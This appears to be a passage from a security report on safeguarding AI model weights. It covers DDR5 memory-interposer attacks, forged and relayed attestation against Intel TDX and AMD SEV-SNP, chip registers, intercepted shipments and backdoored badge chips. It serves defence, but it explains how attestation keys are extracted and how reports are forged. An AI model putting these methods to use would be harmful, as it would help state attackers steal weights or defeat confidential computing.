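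Their board makes a write disappear instead of redirecting it. It makes the module reject the command as faulty and blocks the signal that reports the fault. The old value stays in memory, and the processor later reads it as the new one. In the earlier example, the attacker would only have to keep Tuesday's "no" from being stored. The parts cost $159 per system when the researchers built ten, excluding labour and development. An attacker can install the board in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 boards had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

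On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used lost writes to bypass the lists that determine which memory each virtual machine may reach. Intel's trusted firmware prepares a new list by filling it with empty entries. If those writes are lost, the list still contains whatever the attacker put in that memory beforehand, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address on the server.

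The researchers used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so an attacker would need two on average. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim showed no sign of the change. They also overwrote the fingerprint of a virtual machine they controlled, and the server then signed a valid attestation report for it under the false fingerprint. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode would stop the debug attack but not the forged report. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited. It adds that a simple software patch is not feasible and that both companies again called the attack outside their threat models.

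Two other attacks on AMD's processors needed no physical access to the server. AMD treats the start-up firmware as untrusted, because cloud companies control it, yet relies on it to lock the settings that route data inside the processor. In Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026, researchers at ETH Zürich left those settings unlocked and diverted the security processor's writes so that they had no effect. As a result, the ownership table was never properly set up, although the server reported no problem. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time and allowed the hypervisor to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD responded with firmware updates. A later attack, *Mior* (2026), achieves a similar result by sending the security processor's reads and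 writes to a device that the attacker controls.

Fabricked and DDRop can both produce false attestation reports by dropping important memory writes. AMD fixed Fabricked because its threat model includes hostile firmware. Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix DDRop, because it requires a physical circuit board, which puts it outside their threat models.

### From server memory to model weights

In these experiments, the researchers attacked the main processor's memory, which plugs into slots. They did not steal a frontier model or read the memory of an AI accelerator. A data-centre GPU has its memory in the same sealed package as its processor, so nobody can insert a board between the two in a few minutes.

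But in the arrangement Red Hat describes, the key that decrypts the weights goes first to a trusted execution environment on the main processor. An attacker who can read that environment may find the key there. An attacker who can forge the environment's fingerprint may not need to read it, because the service could send the key straight to the attacker's own virtual machine. In both cases, the attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weights. A service that requires separate proof from the GPU would be harder to deceive. The experiments did not test a complete system of this kind.

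Each interposer compromises only one server. This limits the damage for most cloud customers, since an attacker would have to find the right machine among thousands. But a laboratory that runs a model on 1,000 groups of servers has a full copy of the weights on each group, and if every group uses the same decryption key, one altered server may be enough to steal the weights. Giving each group its own key would prevent a stolen key from decrypting copies elsewhere, but it would not protect the copy on the altered server.

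The laboratory can make the attacker's visit harder by releasing keys only to machines on a list, a measure it might also use to guard against a forged root key. Intel similarly suggests that owners use their platform certificates to prove which machines they control. With such a list, an attacker would have to reach a machine in the laboratory's own racks instead of buying one. Checking the list would not reveal a board added later to a listed machine, because the processor and its certificate would still be genuine.

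### Which fixes need new silicon

Firmware updates have closed the particular gap that BadRAM used. None of the other available measures fully restores freshness on large servers.

| Measure | Against BadRAM | Against Battering RAM | Against DDRop | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias check at start-up | Works | Fails, because the aliases appear later | Fails, because there are no aliases | Firmware update |
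| Locked configuration chip | Prevents rewriting, but not a swapped module | No effect | No effect | Suitable modules |
| Intel's cryptographic integrity mode | Unnecessary where Intel checks for aliases | Gives additional protection | Stops the debug attack but not a forged report | Newer Xeon processor |
| Version numbers checked through a tree | Removes almost all the risk | Should detect old data | Should detect a lost write | New processor design |

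Nobody has built a tree for servers of this size, so its entries against the two interposers are inferred from how it works. If a write were lost, memory would still hold the old data and its old version number, which would no longer match the numbers higher in the tree. Intel's integrity mode lacks those higher numbers. It stores an authentication tag in spare bits that servers already use to correct memory errors, which adds little overhead. *SecDDR* (2022) points out that such tags cannot provide complete protection because an attacker can replay them too. The paper proposes protecting the connection between the processor and its memory instead, which would also require new hardware.

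Chipmakers could also put all of a server's memory inside the processor's package, as they do for GPUs. This would remove the slot that an interposer needs, but it would also limit how much memory a server can have and prevent customers from adding more later.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel can fairly reply that they never promised protection against physical tampering. Intel's published comparison listed the missing guarantees four years before Battering RAM. Asad and colleagues argue that attacks such as BadRAM and Battering RAM confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model, because stopping them would require a different and much more expensive kind of defence. In their view, whoever houses the machines should provide that defence, with guards and locked rooms. Memory encryption still protects customers against hackers who take over a hypervisor and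 against remote administrators, both of which are far more common than people who plant circuit boards.

Under this position, SEV-SNP customers must trust a cloud company not to open the server case, even though it might use its software to spy on them. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the company that operates the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They name three ways to get the brief access that DDRop requires: an insider with access to the racks, tampering in the supply chain, and legal compulsion by a government.

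A state can use all three. Even 1,000 sets of DDRop parts would cost only $159,000, a trivial expense in an OC5 operation. Recruiting a technician or intercepting a delivery is harder, but states have long done both. The exclusion is reasonable for a company that mainly fears criminals on the internet, but a laboratory that counts memory encryption as an independent layer of defence against a state is relying on protection that the manufacturers explicitly do not offer.

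AMD is willing to build physical protection for some customers. In 2026 it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which are made for uses such as defence systems and data-centre networking. These versions have a second layer of silicon that detects tampering and stops the chip from starting. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027 and that AMD does not call the chips tamper-proof. The announcement does not cover the EPYC processors that these researchers attacked.

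Until server processors can detect stale memory, the laboratory or its cloud company has to restrict physical access to the machines. Either can send technicians to the racks only in pairs, seal the cases, and inspect the memory slots on delivery and after every repair. A laboratory that rents its servers has to get the cloud company to promise these measures and have its own staff check that the company carries them out.

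## Forged attestation: WireTap, TEE.fail and the relay problem

Guards and sealed cases protect only the machines they surround. The key-management service that releases the weights' decryption key communicates with machines over a network, and uses a signed report to check whether the machine requesting the key is one of those protected. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extract the signing keys Intel servers use for these reports. An attacker with one of these signing keys can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected server. An attacker without one can sometimes get the same result by relaying the service's challenge to a genuine server.

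### How a report releases the decryption key

The exchange begins when a server that is about to load a model asks for the decryption key.

1. The service sends the server a nonce.
2. The virtual machine that will run the model creates a new key pair. It asks the processor for a report containing the measurement of its code, the nonce and a fingerprint of the new public key. Intel's TDX leaves 64 bytes of each report free for data of this kind.
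3. The service checks the report in the usual way.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the new public key and sends it. Only the virtual machine that holds the matching private key can read it.

The weights end up on a GPU, so the service should also require the GPU's report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines the two reports, in which the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the attestation chain validates. Nvidia fuses a secret into each GPU, and the GPU mixes it with measurements of its firmware to derive its attestation key. The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates and checks an online Nvidia service for revocations, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). If these checks succeed, they establish that the verifier is dealing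 with an Nvidia-made GPU in confidential mode, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the Hopper generation.

A GPU needs a main processor that supports confidential computing to provide this protection. *C8s* (2026) calls that processor the trust anchor of the whole arrangement, and Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depends on it. An attacker who can forge the main processor's report therefore has a good chance of getting past the GPU's report too.

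On Intel servers, the signature comes from a chain of keys, which *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) traces. Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) for each machine. The PCK certifies an attestation key created on the same machine, and the attestation key signs the reports. Two small Intel programs handle these keys inside SGX enclaves. The enclaves' memory is encrypted, but it sits in the same removable modules as the rest of the server's memory.

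### Reading a key from encrypted memory

The unchanging encryption that permits replay on Intel's and AMD's servers also leaks information, because an eavesdropper can see when a value repeats without decrypting it. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at some address, and the eavesdropper knows which one it stored once, they can work out every later answer stored there by comparing ciphertexts.

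WireTap exploited this on servers with DDR4 memory and third-generation Xeon processors. The researchers placed a passive interposer on the memory bus and built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to the few values the data could have. Intel acknowledged that the method can reach SGX attestation keys. News of WireTap came out at the beginning of October (Underhill, 2025, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*), and by the end of the month the researchers had extended the method to DDR5.

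*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the later attack. To sign with ECDSA, a program multiplies a fixed point on a curve by the secret number k. To save time, it prepares a table of multiples of that point and fetches one entry for each group of bits in k. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 fetches. The researchers learned what the entries looked like when encrypted, watched which one the program fetched each time, and so recovered k. One signature was enough, because anyone who knows its k can calculate the private key with the equation that Roche used against the YubiKey.

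Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK this way from a fifth-generation Xeon server whose status in Intel's system was "UpToDate", meaning it had every security update. They believe they are the first to do this from start to finish on a fully updated TDX machine. Intel (2025) lists the affected DDR5 platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

The attacker has to control the server's operating system and fit the interposer. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. RAND's lowest class of attacker could afford this, though few amateurs would have the skill. An attacker who only needs any valid Intel key can buy a server on the open market instead of entering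 a data centre.

The result on AMD's processors was narrower. Chuang and colleagues attacked a Zen 5 server with a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a device on the wiring. They recovered signing keys that belonged to a program inside the protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The difference matters for forgery because Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026).

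### What the researchers did with the key

With the PCK, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and use them on any computer to sign any SGX or TDX report. The certificates in such a forgery are genuine up to and including the PCK's. The verifier sees a fully updated Intel machine running approved code, but the code runs without protection and the machine's owner can read all its memory.

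The researchers tested this on working systems. BuilderNet uses TDX to stop its server operators from cheating as they assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. With forged reports, an operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of other people's transactions without detection. The researchers also targeted dstack, a kit for running software under TDX that supports Nvidia's confidential computing as well.

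The researchers obtained a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged TDX report. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, accepted both reports while their workloads ran unprotected. A key-management service that checked the reports in the same way would send the decryption key for the weights to the attacker's machine.

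These tests mostly concerned blockchain networks, many of which admit anyone with a valid attestation report. An AI laboratory's key-management service should be closed to outsiders, so an attacker would need access to the laboratory's network and a copy of the encrypted weights before a forged report was any use. A state that has stolen an employee's session may already have both. Attestation is then the last barrier, and if the laboratory relies on it alone to release the key, a forged report could let the state decrypt the weights.

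In another experiment, Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain whose validators (the computers that process its transactions) all hold that key in their enclaves. They read one validator's private key directly from memory, without using a forged report, and used it to get the master key. Securing Intel's own signing enclaves would not have prevented this. A laboratory that gives every server the same key for its weights creates a similar weakness.

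### Replies from Intel and AMD

On 28 October 2025 Intel responded to TEE.fail by calling physical attacks out of scope, as it had with Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update could change how current processors encrypt memory, and they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, also considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

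Intel has a procedure, *Trusted Computing Base Recovery*, for restoring trust in machines after it fixes a flaw. Operators install the latest components, and verifiers can then use attestation to tell updated machines from outdated ones. The PCK depends on the security version of the machine's components, so an update gives the machine a new PCK, and a verifier that requires the latest version would reject reports made with the old key. But the update does not change the memory encryption, so an attacker who still has the server can extract the new key too.

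The main change since then is that Intel now offers Platform Ownership Endorsements, which are signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a particular owner. Customers can use them to check who owns a server, and Intel proposes them as a countermeasure to physical attacks. They do not stop anyone from extracting a key, but they make a key from a stranger's server less useful.

### Relay: a genuine chip in another place

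An attacker may be able to relay a genuine attestation report instead of forging one. Suppose an intruder controls an unprotected machine in the laboratory's network and has rented a genuine confidential server elsewhere. The intruder runs the approved code on the rented server and uses the unprotected machine to request the weights' key from the key-management service. The machine forwards the service's nonce to the rented server, which returns a valid report, and the machine passes that report to the service. Researchers call this a cuckoo attack. The report has a valid signature and a fresh nonce, but these cannot be used to identify which chip produced it.

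The attack fails if the service follows step 4 and encrypts its reply with the public key named in the report, because the private key is inside the rented server and the intruder's machine cannot read the reply. It succeeds if the service instead sends the key back over the connection the report came in on. Even with correct encryption, an intruder who owns the genuine server can use the relay to have the weights' key sent there, then read the decrypted key from memory with an interposer installed in the server.

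Attackers can also combine evidence from several machines. Rezabek and colleagues describe a "mix-and-match" attack in which the protected virtual machine runs on the attacker's own server, while a security chip in a reputable data centre supplies the evidence about location. Each piece of evidence is genuine, but the verifier wrongly treats them all as describing one machine. TEE.fail exploited the same error with a borrowed GPU report.

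*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a test for whether two pieces of software are on the same machine. Each derives a key from the hardware it runs on, and one encrypts a nonce for the other to decrypt. If an attacker has relayed the request to a different machine, the keys differ and the nonce does not decrypt correctly. The test does not check where the machine is, so it would still pass if both pieces ran on a single machine on the attacker's premises.

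### Binding the report to the connection

Servers normally communicate over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In attested TLS, the server supplies an attestation report along with its usual certificate, so that the client can check that the encrypted connection ends inside a trusted execution environment. The security of this check depends on exactly what the report contains.

The attestation reports from Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for running AI, included the public half of a temporary key but did not identify the connection. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* explains that an attacker who extracted the private half could relay or divert the session, on both AMD and Intel machines. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697*, published on 26 March 2026, rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, on the assumption that the attack requires local access and is difficult. The flaw affected versions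 0.4.0 to 0.8.2.

A stronger method uses a TLS exporter, a value that both ends of a connection compute from the secrets they have just agreed on. Suppose the service and the intruder share secret z₁, and the intruder and the genuine server share secret z₂. The genuine server computes x₂ = F(z₂), where F is a one-way function, and puts it in the report with the nonce. The service computes x₁ = F(z₁) and compares it with x₂. The two values differ, so the service rejects the report even if the intruder has stolen the temporary key.

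Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, who found the Cocos flaw, reported to the group that maintains TLS that evidence not bound through exporters remains open to relay. Their message, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, describes attacks they found with ProVerif, a program for analysing protocols. It argues against attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree their secrets. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026, makes the same case against a revised proposal, because the value that proposal uses to tie the report to the connection contains no shared secret. The draft says that attestation after the handshake may prevent relay.

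Sakurai is less worried about designs that bind the report to the server's certificate. A relay against them requires a leaked private key, and Sakurai assumes that only a physical attack could leak one. Proof that the server is in a guarded building would then be enough. But this assumption excludes bugs in the server's software and unknown flaws in the trusted execution environment. A laboratory facing a state with a stock of zero-days should account for both, and using a TLS exporter to bind the report to the session takes very little effort.

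Binding does not help against a stolen attestation key. The attacker holds one end of the connection, so they can compute x₁ and sign a forged report that contains it.

### A register of the operator's own chips

If the service accepts any genuine chip, its security depends on the worst-guarded compatible server in the world, however well the laboratory guards its own. An attacker can buy a compatible server, take as long as they need to extract its key, and forge reports for any number of machines that don't exist. The service can prevent this by accepting only chips on a register.

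Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a design for such a register. When a server arrives, the operator reads the chip's unique identifier from manufacturer-signed data and issues its own certificate for that identifier. Sakurai uses the chip identifier because attestation keys change with every security update, so a register of public keys would soon go out of date. At each attestation, the verifier does the usual checks, then compares the identifier in the manufacturer's evidence with the one in the operator's certificate. The prototype added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel's systems.

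A register works even against an attacker who has extracted a key, because Intel's certificate ties each PCK to the identifier of the machine it came from. The attacker can put any measurement in a forged report, but to claim a different chip's identifier they would need a certificate that only Intel can sign. A report forged with a key from a second-hand server therefore carries that server's identifier, which is not on the laboratory's register.

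| Machines the service accepts | What a forger needs |
|---|---|
| Any genuine chip with approved code | A key from any compatible server, including one bought for the purpose |
| Any server of one cloud company | A key from one of that company's servers |
| Only servers on the laboratory's register | A key from one of those servers |
| Registered servers, with a separate weights key for each group | A key from a server in the group whose encrypted weights the forger has copied |

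Even under the strictest rule, if a technician extracts the PCK from one registered server, the attacker can impersonate that server from anywhere, and one successful request is enough to obtain a key to a full copy of the weights. The rule still helps the defender, because the state has to extract the PCK at a particular rack, where there is a good chance that somebody will notice.

Intel's endorsements follow a similar plan for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, lets the customer decide which owners to accept. A laboratory that accepts a cloud company as an owner gets the second row of the table, and it needs a narrower list to reach the third. AMD has had a related feature for longer. Cloud companies that register with AMD can sign reports with a key that identifies the server's owner,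 but Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as limiting this feature to cloud companies.

The register also creates a new master secret, the key that signs its certificates. Anyone who steals it can enrol their own server, just as the holder of Microsoft's consumer key could create sessions. The laboratory can keep the key in a hardware module that is offline between deliveries, and require two people to approve each new entry. It should also register its GPUs, since each has its own identity certificate, and record which server each one belongs in. It could then detect a report borrowed from a GPU outside the server.

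### Checking where the machine is

Customers who rent whatever servers the cloud company assigns cannot compile a register, but they want evidence that a server is in a proper data centre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation does not show a machine's physical location, and proposes a test that links a GPU's timing behaviour to a location on the network.

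Timing alone can locate a chip only roughly, because variation in the chip's signing time can hide the delay from a long detour. Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a signed answer from a virtual security chip and 550 for a physical one. Timing may show which continent a chip is on, which would be useful for the export controls that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, but it cannot distinguish the laboratory's building from a warehouse across the city.

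Rezabek and colleagues' design, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a second root of trust instead. It requires one report from Intel's processor and another from the server's TPM, which the cloud company has certified as its own. Both reports contain measurements of the software that started the virtual machine, and the verifier checks that they agree. A version for rented bare-metal servers, where the customer installs the hypervisor, also ties the virtual TPM's signing key to the measured start-up software. This makes it much harder to use evidence from another machine.

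Their mathematical proof assumes that nobody can forge hardware signatures, but an attacker with an extracted PCK can. Such an attacker could perhaps rent a virtual machine in the right data centre, collect a genuine TPM report from it, and forge a matching Intel report for a computer somewhere else. The verifier would need a register of chip identifiers to detect this. The design also cannot yet use AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the running measurements that the comparison requires. It adds the TPM's weaknesses to the processor's, and some TPMs contain the Infineon flaw behind EUCLEAK.

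The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations, some of which use blockchain technology, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members may visit a machine or attach tamper-evident radio tags to it before it is added, and each addition needs a majority vote. These checks are slow, but a signed statement from a witness who saw the server in its rack is better evidence of its location than any attestation the server signs itself.

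All of these methods require trusting whoever runs the building. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering with a customer's server. That is a reasonable argument about the company's management, but it is weaker if a technician has been recruited or a government orders the tampering.

### Revoking a stolen key

Once a laboratory knows that someone has extracted a key, it can immediately remove the machine from its register. Waiting for the manufacturer to act takes longer, because somebody has to report the theft and the manufacturer has to update its revocation data. In Sakurai's tests, checking the operator's list of revoked certificates added less than a millisecond.

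Intel's draft has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement, so it relies on expiry dates. The default lifetime in Intel's software is five years. If an owner sold a server after two years, a verifier with no other way to learn of the sale would attribute the server to the old owner for three more. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and suggest renewing endorsements whenever Intel's recovery process renews the machine's own certificates.

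Discovering that a PCK has been extracted is harder, because the key, like a copied security key, gives no sign that it has been copied. The key-management service can watch for requests made in the name of a server that already has the weights loaded, or requests from the wrong part of the network. It can also refuse all requests outside planned restarts. If 1,000 servers each restart once a month, the service would receive about 33 requests a day, few enough for staff to match each one to a planned restart.

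None of this detects a key extracted before the laboratory owned the server. An attacker who has the machine for a few days during shipping could copy its PCK, remove the interposer and send the server on. The laboratory would find no foreign part in the case and would then enter the compromised chip in its register. Sakurai and Rezabek et al. both leave tampering before delivery outside their threat models. Sakurai suggests that operators use Intel's SGX Factory Reset to reset the platform's attestation data when they install a server, so that they do not rely on keys from before it arrived.

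## Substituted components: intercepted shipments, counterfeit equipment and backdoored card chips

Someone who has a server for a few days during shipping can copy its attestation key and also plant something in the machine, such as an extra circuit board or altered firmware. A dishonest seller can deliver a different machine from the one ordered, and a chip's maker can build in a way around its protection. The buyer needs a different check for each of these attacks.

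| Case | What the buyer receives | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Part swapped or added in transit | A genuine machine with something foreign inside | Comparing the machine with a parts list and images from the factory |
| Counterfeit | An older or cheaper device under a false label | Demanding a signature from a key that the maker certified for that model |
| Genuine part with altered firmware | The right hardware running someone else's code | Measuring the firmware with code that the attacker cannot change |
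| Genuine part with a hostile design | Exactly what the maker meant to sell | Studying the design independently |

### Interception on the way to the customer

The best public evidence that states tamper with equipment in transit comes from the US National Security Agency. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article by the head of the department for Access and Target Development, describes how the agency intercepts servers and routers on their way to its targets and redirects them to a secret location. There, employees of its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, install "beacon implants" that later contact the agency over the network, then repack the devices and send them on. The article became public in May 2014 with Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (Engadget, 2014). Greenwald wrote that the agency repackages the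 devices with a factory seal, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*, so an intact seal is weak evidence that nobody has opened the box.

According to the article, the NSA put implants in devices it knew were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for use in the country's internet backbone. Several months later, one of the implants connected back to the agency, which discovered that Syria's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. This gave the NSA its first access to the mobile network, and it could now automatically collect call records showing who phoned whom and where they were. It later reached other mobile networks in the region. The NSA counted such interceptions among the unit's most productive operations because they put access points inside networks that are otherwise hard to enter.

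To do this, an agency has to know which parcel is going to which customer and have some control over the route. Greenwald's account concerns equipment exported from the United States, where the NSA had both. An American AI laboratory gives other states a similar opportunity if it buys boards that factories in Asia make and assemble.

The article leaves out the technical details. One of its photographs shows a box with the logo of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, and Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* covers the company's protest to the US president. Cisco concluded in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document identified no specific Cisco products, no implant techniques and no new vulnerabilities. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the implants were chips or software, or whether an implanted device would pass a modern attestation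 check. They do know that the beacon had to contact its operators. A laboratory can block or monitor outgoing connections from the servers that hold weights, though this fails against an implant with its own radio.

A better-known claim about tampering remains disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server mainboards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached nearly 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. All three named companies denied it. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The method is plausible, since a subcontractor's factory offers more time and better tools than a parcel depot, but the report is much weaker evidence of tampering than the NSA's own description of its work.

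### Counterfeit network equipment

On 1 May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy of Miami to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment. He ran at least 19 companies and about 25 shopfronts on Amazon and eBay. The Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024) describes how he imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong. Most were older, cheaper models, some second-hand or discarded, which the counterfeiters had modified to look like new, more expensive ones. They added pirated Cisco software, false labels and factory-style packaging.

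Cisco's software checked that the hardware was authentic, but the counterfeiters often added components to bypass the check. They could do this because it ran inside a device they had in front of them. A buyer gets stronger assurance by sending the device a nonce and verifying the signed answer, because the counterfeiter then has to produce a valid signature rather than just suppress a failed check. But a discarded device sold under a false label may still have its own genuine key, in which case its signature will verify. The buyer can detect this only by comparing the model or serial number in the certificate with the label.

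Prosecutors described a crime for profit and did not allege espionage. The case still matters for defending against states because investigators found the devices in classified information systems and in platforms that support American fighter jets and bombers. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022. Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters telling him to stop, and his side replied at least twice with forged documents. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Onur Aksoy (Pro Network)* puts the retail value of genuine versions of the goods at over $1 billion.

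Aksoy's counterfeits often failed, which gave customers a reason to look inside. A state would make sure its counterfeits worked, but it could not easily choose who bought them from an online shop. Counterfeits therefore suit an attacker who wants access to many organisations better than one who wants a particular laboratory's weights. Buying directly from the manufacturer removes most of this risk. The risk tends to return when a part fails at night and needs replacing quickly, or when the manufacturer has stopped selling it and only a broker has one in stock.

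### Altered firmware in genuine equipment

An attacker can leave every component in place and change the code that starts the machine. *JETPLOW* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces a page from a leaked NSA catalogue describing an implant for two families of Cisco firewalls. The implant sits in the firmware and modifies the firewall's operating system at each start, so that another NSA program remains there. If that program does not support the operating system, the implant can install a permanent backdoor instead.

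Interception may not be necessary. Schneier's *HEADWATER* (2014) reproduces the catalogue entry for a backdoor for certain routers made by the Chinese company Huawei. NSA staff would send it over the internet and use an upgrade command to write it into the boot ROM, the memory holding the code a router runs first. It would take effect when the router restarted. The catalogue describes what the tools could do but not how often anyone used them. Each tool was made for a whole product line, so the agency could have reused it on any suitable device.

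Altering the firmware does not affect the maker's certificate, which authenticates the hardware's key. A measurement can expose the change, but only if the measuring code starts before the altered code and is itself safe from being rewritten by the attacker. A check that began with the firewall's operating system would start too late to detect JETPLOW.

A server also contains many smaller devices that run their own firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre equipment, asks whether a network adapter still has the firmware its manufacturer installed. It holds that cloud companies cannot rely on purchase agreements or attestation alone, and that devices need protection that refuses unauthorised code at every stage from design to operation. The BadRAM attack, for example, undermined a processor's attestation by altering only a few bytes in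 an ordinary memory module.

### A hidden key in access-card chips

Many staff badges are MIFARE Classic cards, a type that the Dutch company NXP developed. The card's memory has sectors, each locked with its own keys. A building's access system stores a person's credentials in one or more sectors, and the card releases them only to a reader that has the right key, so copying the card requires the keys. Researchers had long known how to work out the keys from many NXP cards. In 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, China's leading maker of unlicensed compatible chips, responded with the FM11RF08S, which had countermeasures against every known attack that needs only the card.

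In 2024 the French security company Quarkslab found that the FM11RF08S chip also accepts a key that no customer set. Its researcher sent the card unusual commands, and one of them allowed a login with an unknown key. He recovered the key and found that it was the same on every FM11RF08S. An attacker who has this key and holds a card for a few minutes can work out all the card's other keys and copy it. *MIFARE Classic* (Teuwen) gives the full analysis.

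Customers can normally limit the damage from a stolen card key by giving every card different keys. The hidden key defeats this precaution because it works on every card, whatever keys the customer has chosen. The attacker still has to get close to the card of someone who can open the right door. Quarkslab also showed that anyone in the supply chain could carry out the attacks instantly.

It is unclear who put the key there or why. The previous Fudan generation has a different hidden key, which Quarkslab also found in old cards from NXP and Germany's Infineon. This makes a secret order from Chinese intelligence a less obvious explanation, since one designer copying a factory test function from another would leave the same pattern. No published evidence shows a state using either key. Customers are equally exposed whatever the motive, because anyone can now look up the keys.

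These chips would pass any test of authenticity, since Fudan made them and they work as Fudan designed them. Many customers do not know they have them. Suppliers have sold Fudan chips as MIFARE Classic, and Quarkslab found them in hotels across the United States, Europe and India. The protocol is also broken, so an attacker with access to the reader can recover keys from cards of any make. Replacing the cards is cheap for a laboratory. At $10 a card, new badges for 5,000 people would cost $50,000, plus the cost of readers that reject the old type. Quarkslab recommends more secure cards but warns that it cannot guarantee they have no hidden keys.

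### How a component proves its origin

According to NIST, the US standards agency, organisations have no cost-effective way to tell which products are genuine and unaltered. Manufacturers are trying to solve this with keys and certificates. Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, is an example of this approach inside a single chip.

1. In the factory, the maker sets a 512-bit secret in the chip's one-time fuses. The chip derives a key pair from it, and the maker signs a certificate for the public key. Other fuses hold a fingerprint of the maker's own public keys, according to CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that publishes the design.
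2. At each start, the chip checks the maker's signature on the firmware and measures the firmware before running it. It also checks a version number, which keeps an attacker from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws.
3. The chip derives a new secret for the next stage from its current secret and the measurement: K_new = F(K_old, H(firmware)), where F is a one-way function and H a hash function. The firmware receives K_new but never K_old.
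4. When the buyer sends a nonce, the chip signs a report of its measurements with a key that leads back through certificates to the factory secret.

If an attacker gets altered firmware past the signature check, the firmware receives a different key in step 3, and the certificate for that key includes the altered measurement. The altered firmware cannot recover the key that the approved version would have received.

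Caliptra also has 256 bits of fuses for "field entropy", random data that can be added after the chip leaves the factory. The chip can derive a second identity from this data and the factory secret. Someone who copied only the factory secret before delivery could not compute that identity. The new owner still has to confirm that the second identity belongs to the chip in the machine, and someone who reads the chip's secrets after delivery can copy both identities.

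A certified chip may be installed on an altered board, so the buyer also needs a record of the rest of the machine. This is usually a platform certificate, a signed list of the machine's parts and their serial numbers when it left the factory. On delivery, a program reads the serial numbers from the parts and compares them with the list. NIST built a demonstration with verification tools from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel, and the NSA contributed a tool for checking a machine's integrity at start-up. The comparison catches a careless swap but is weaker against a deliberate one, because many parts report their serial number as plain data that no cryptographic key authenticates, so a substitute can report the number of the part it replaced.

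Apple adds physical inspection for the servers in Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests too demanding for iPhones and other devices to handle themselves. It assumed that an attacker would have enough skill and access to defeat some of the hardware's protection. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company lists the components of each server and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the case and activates a tamper switch. When the server arrives at the data centre, several teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an observer from another company watches. Apple issues a certificate for the keys inside the server's chip only after these checks, and a user's device refuses to send data to a server without one.

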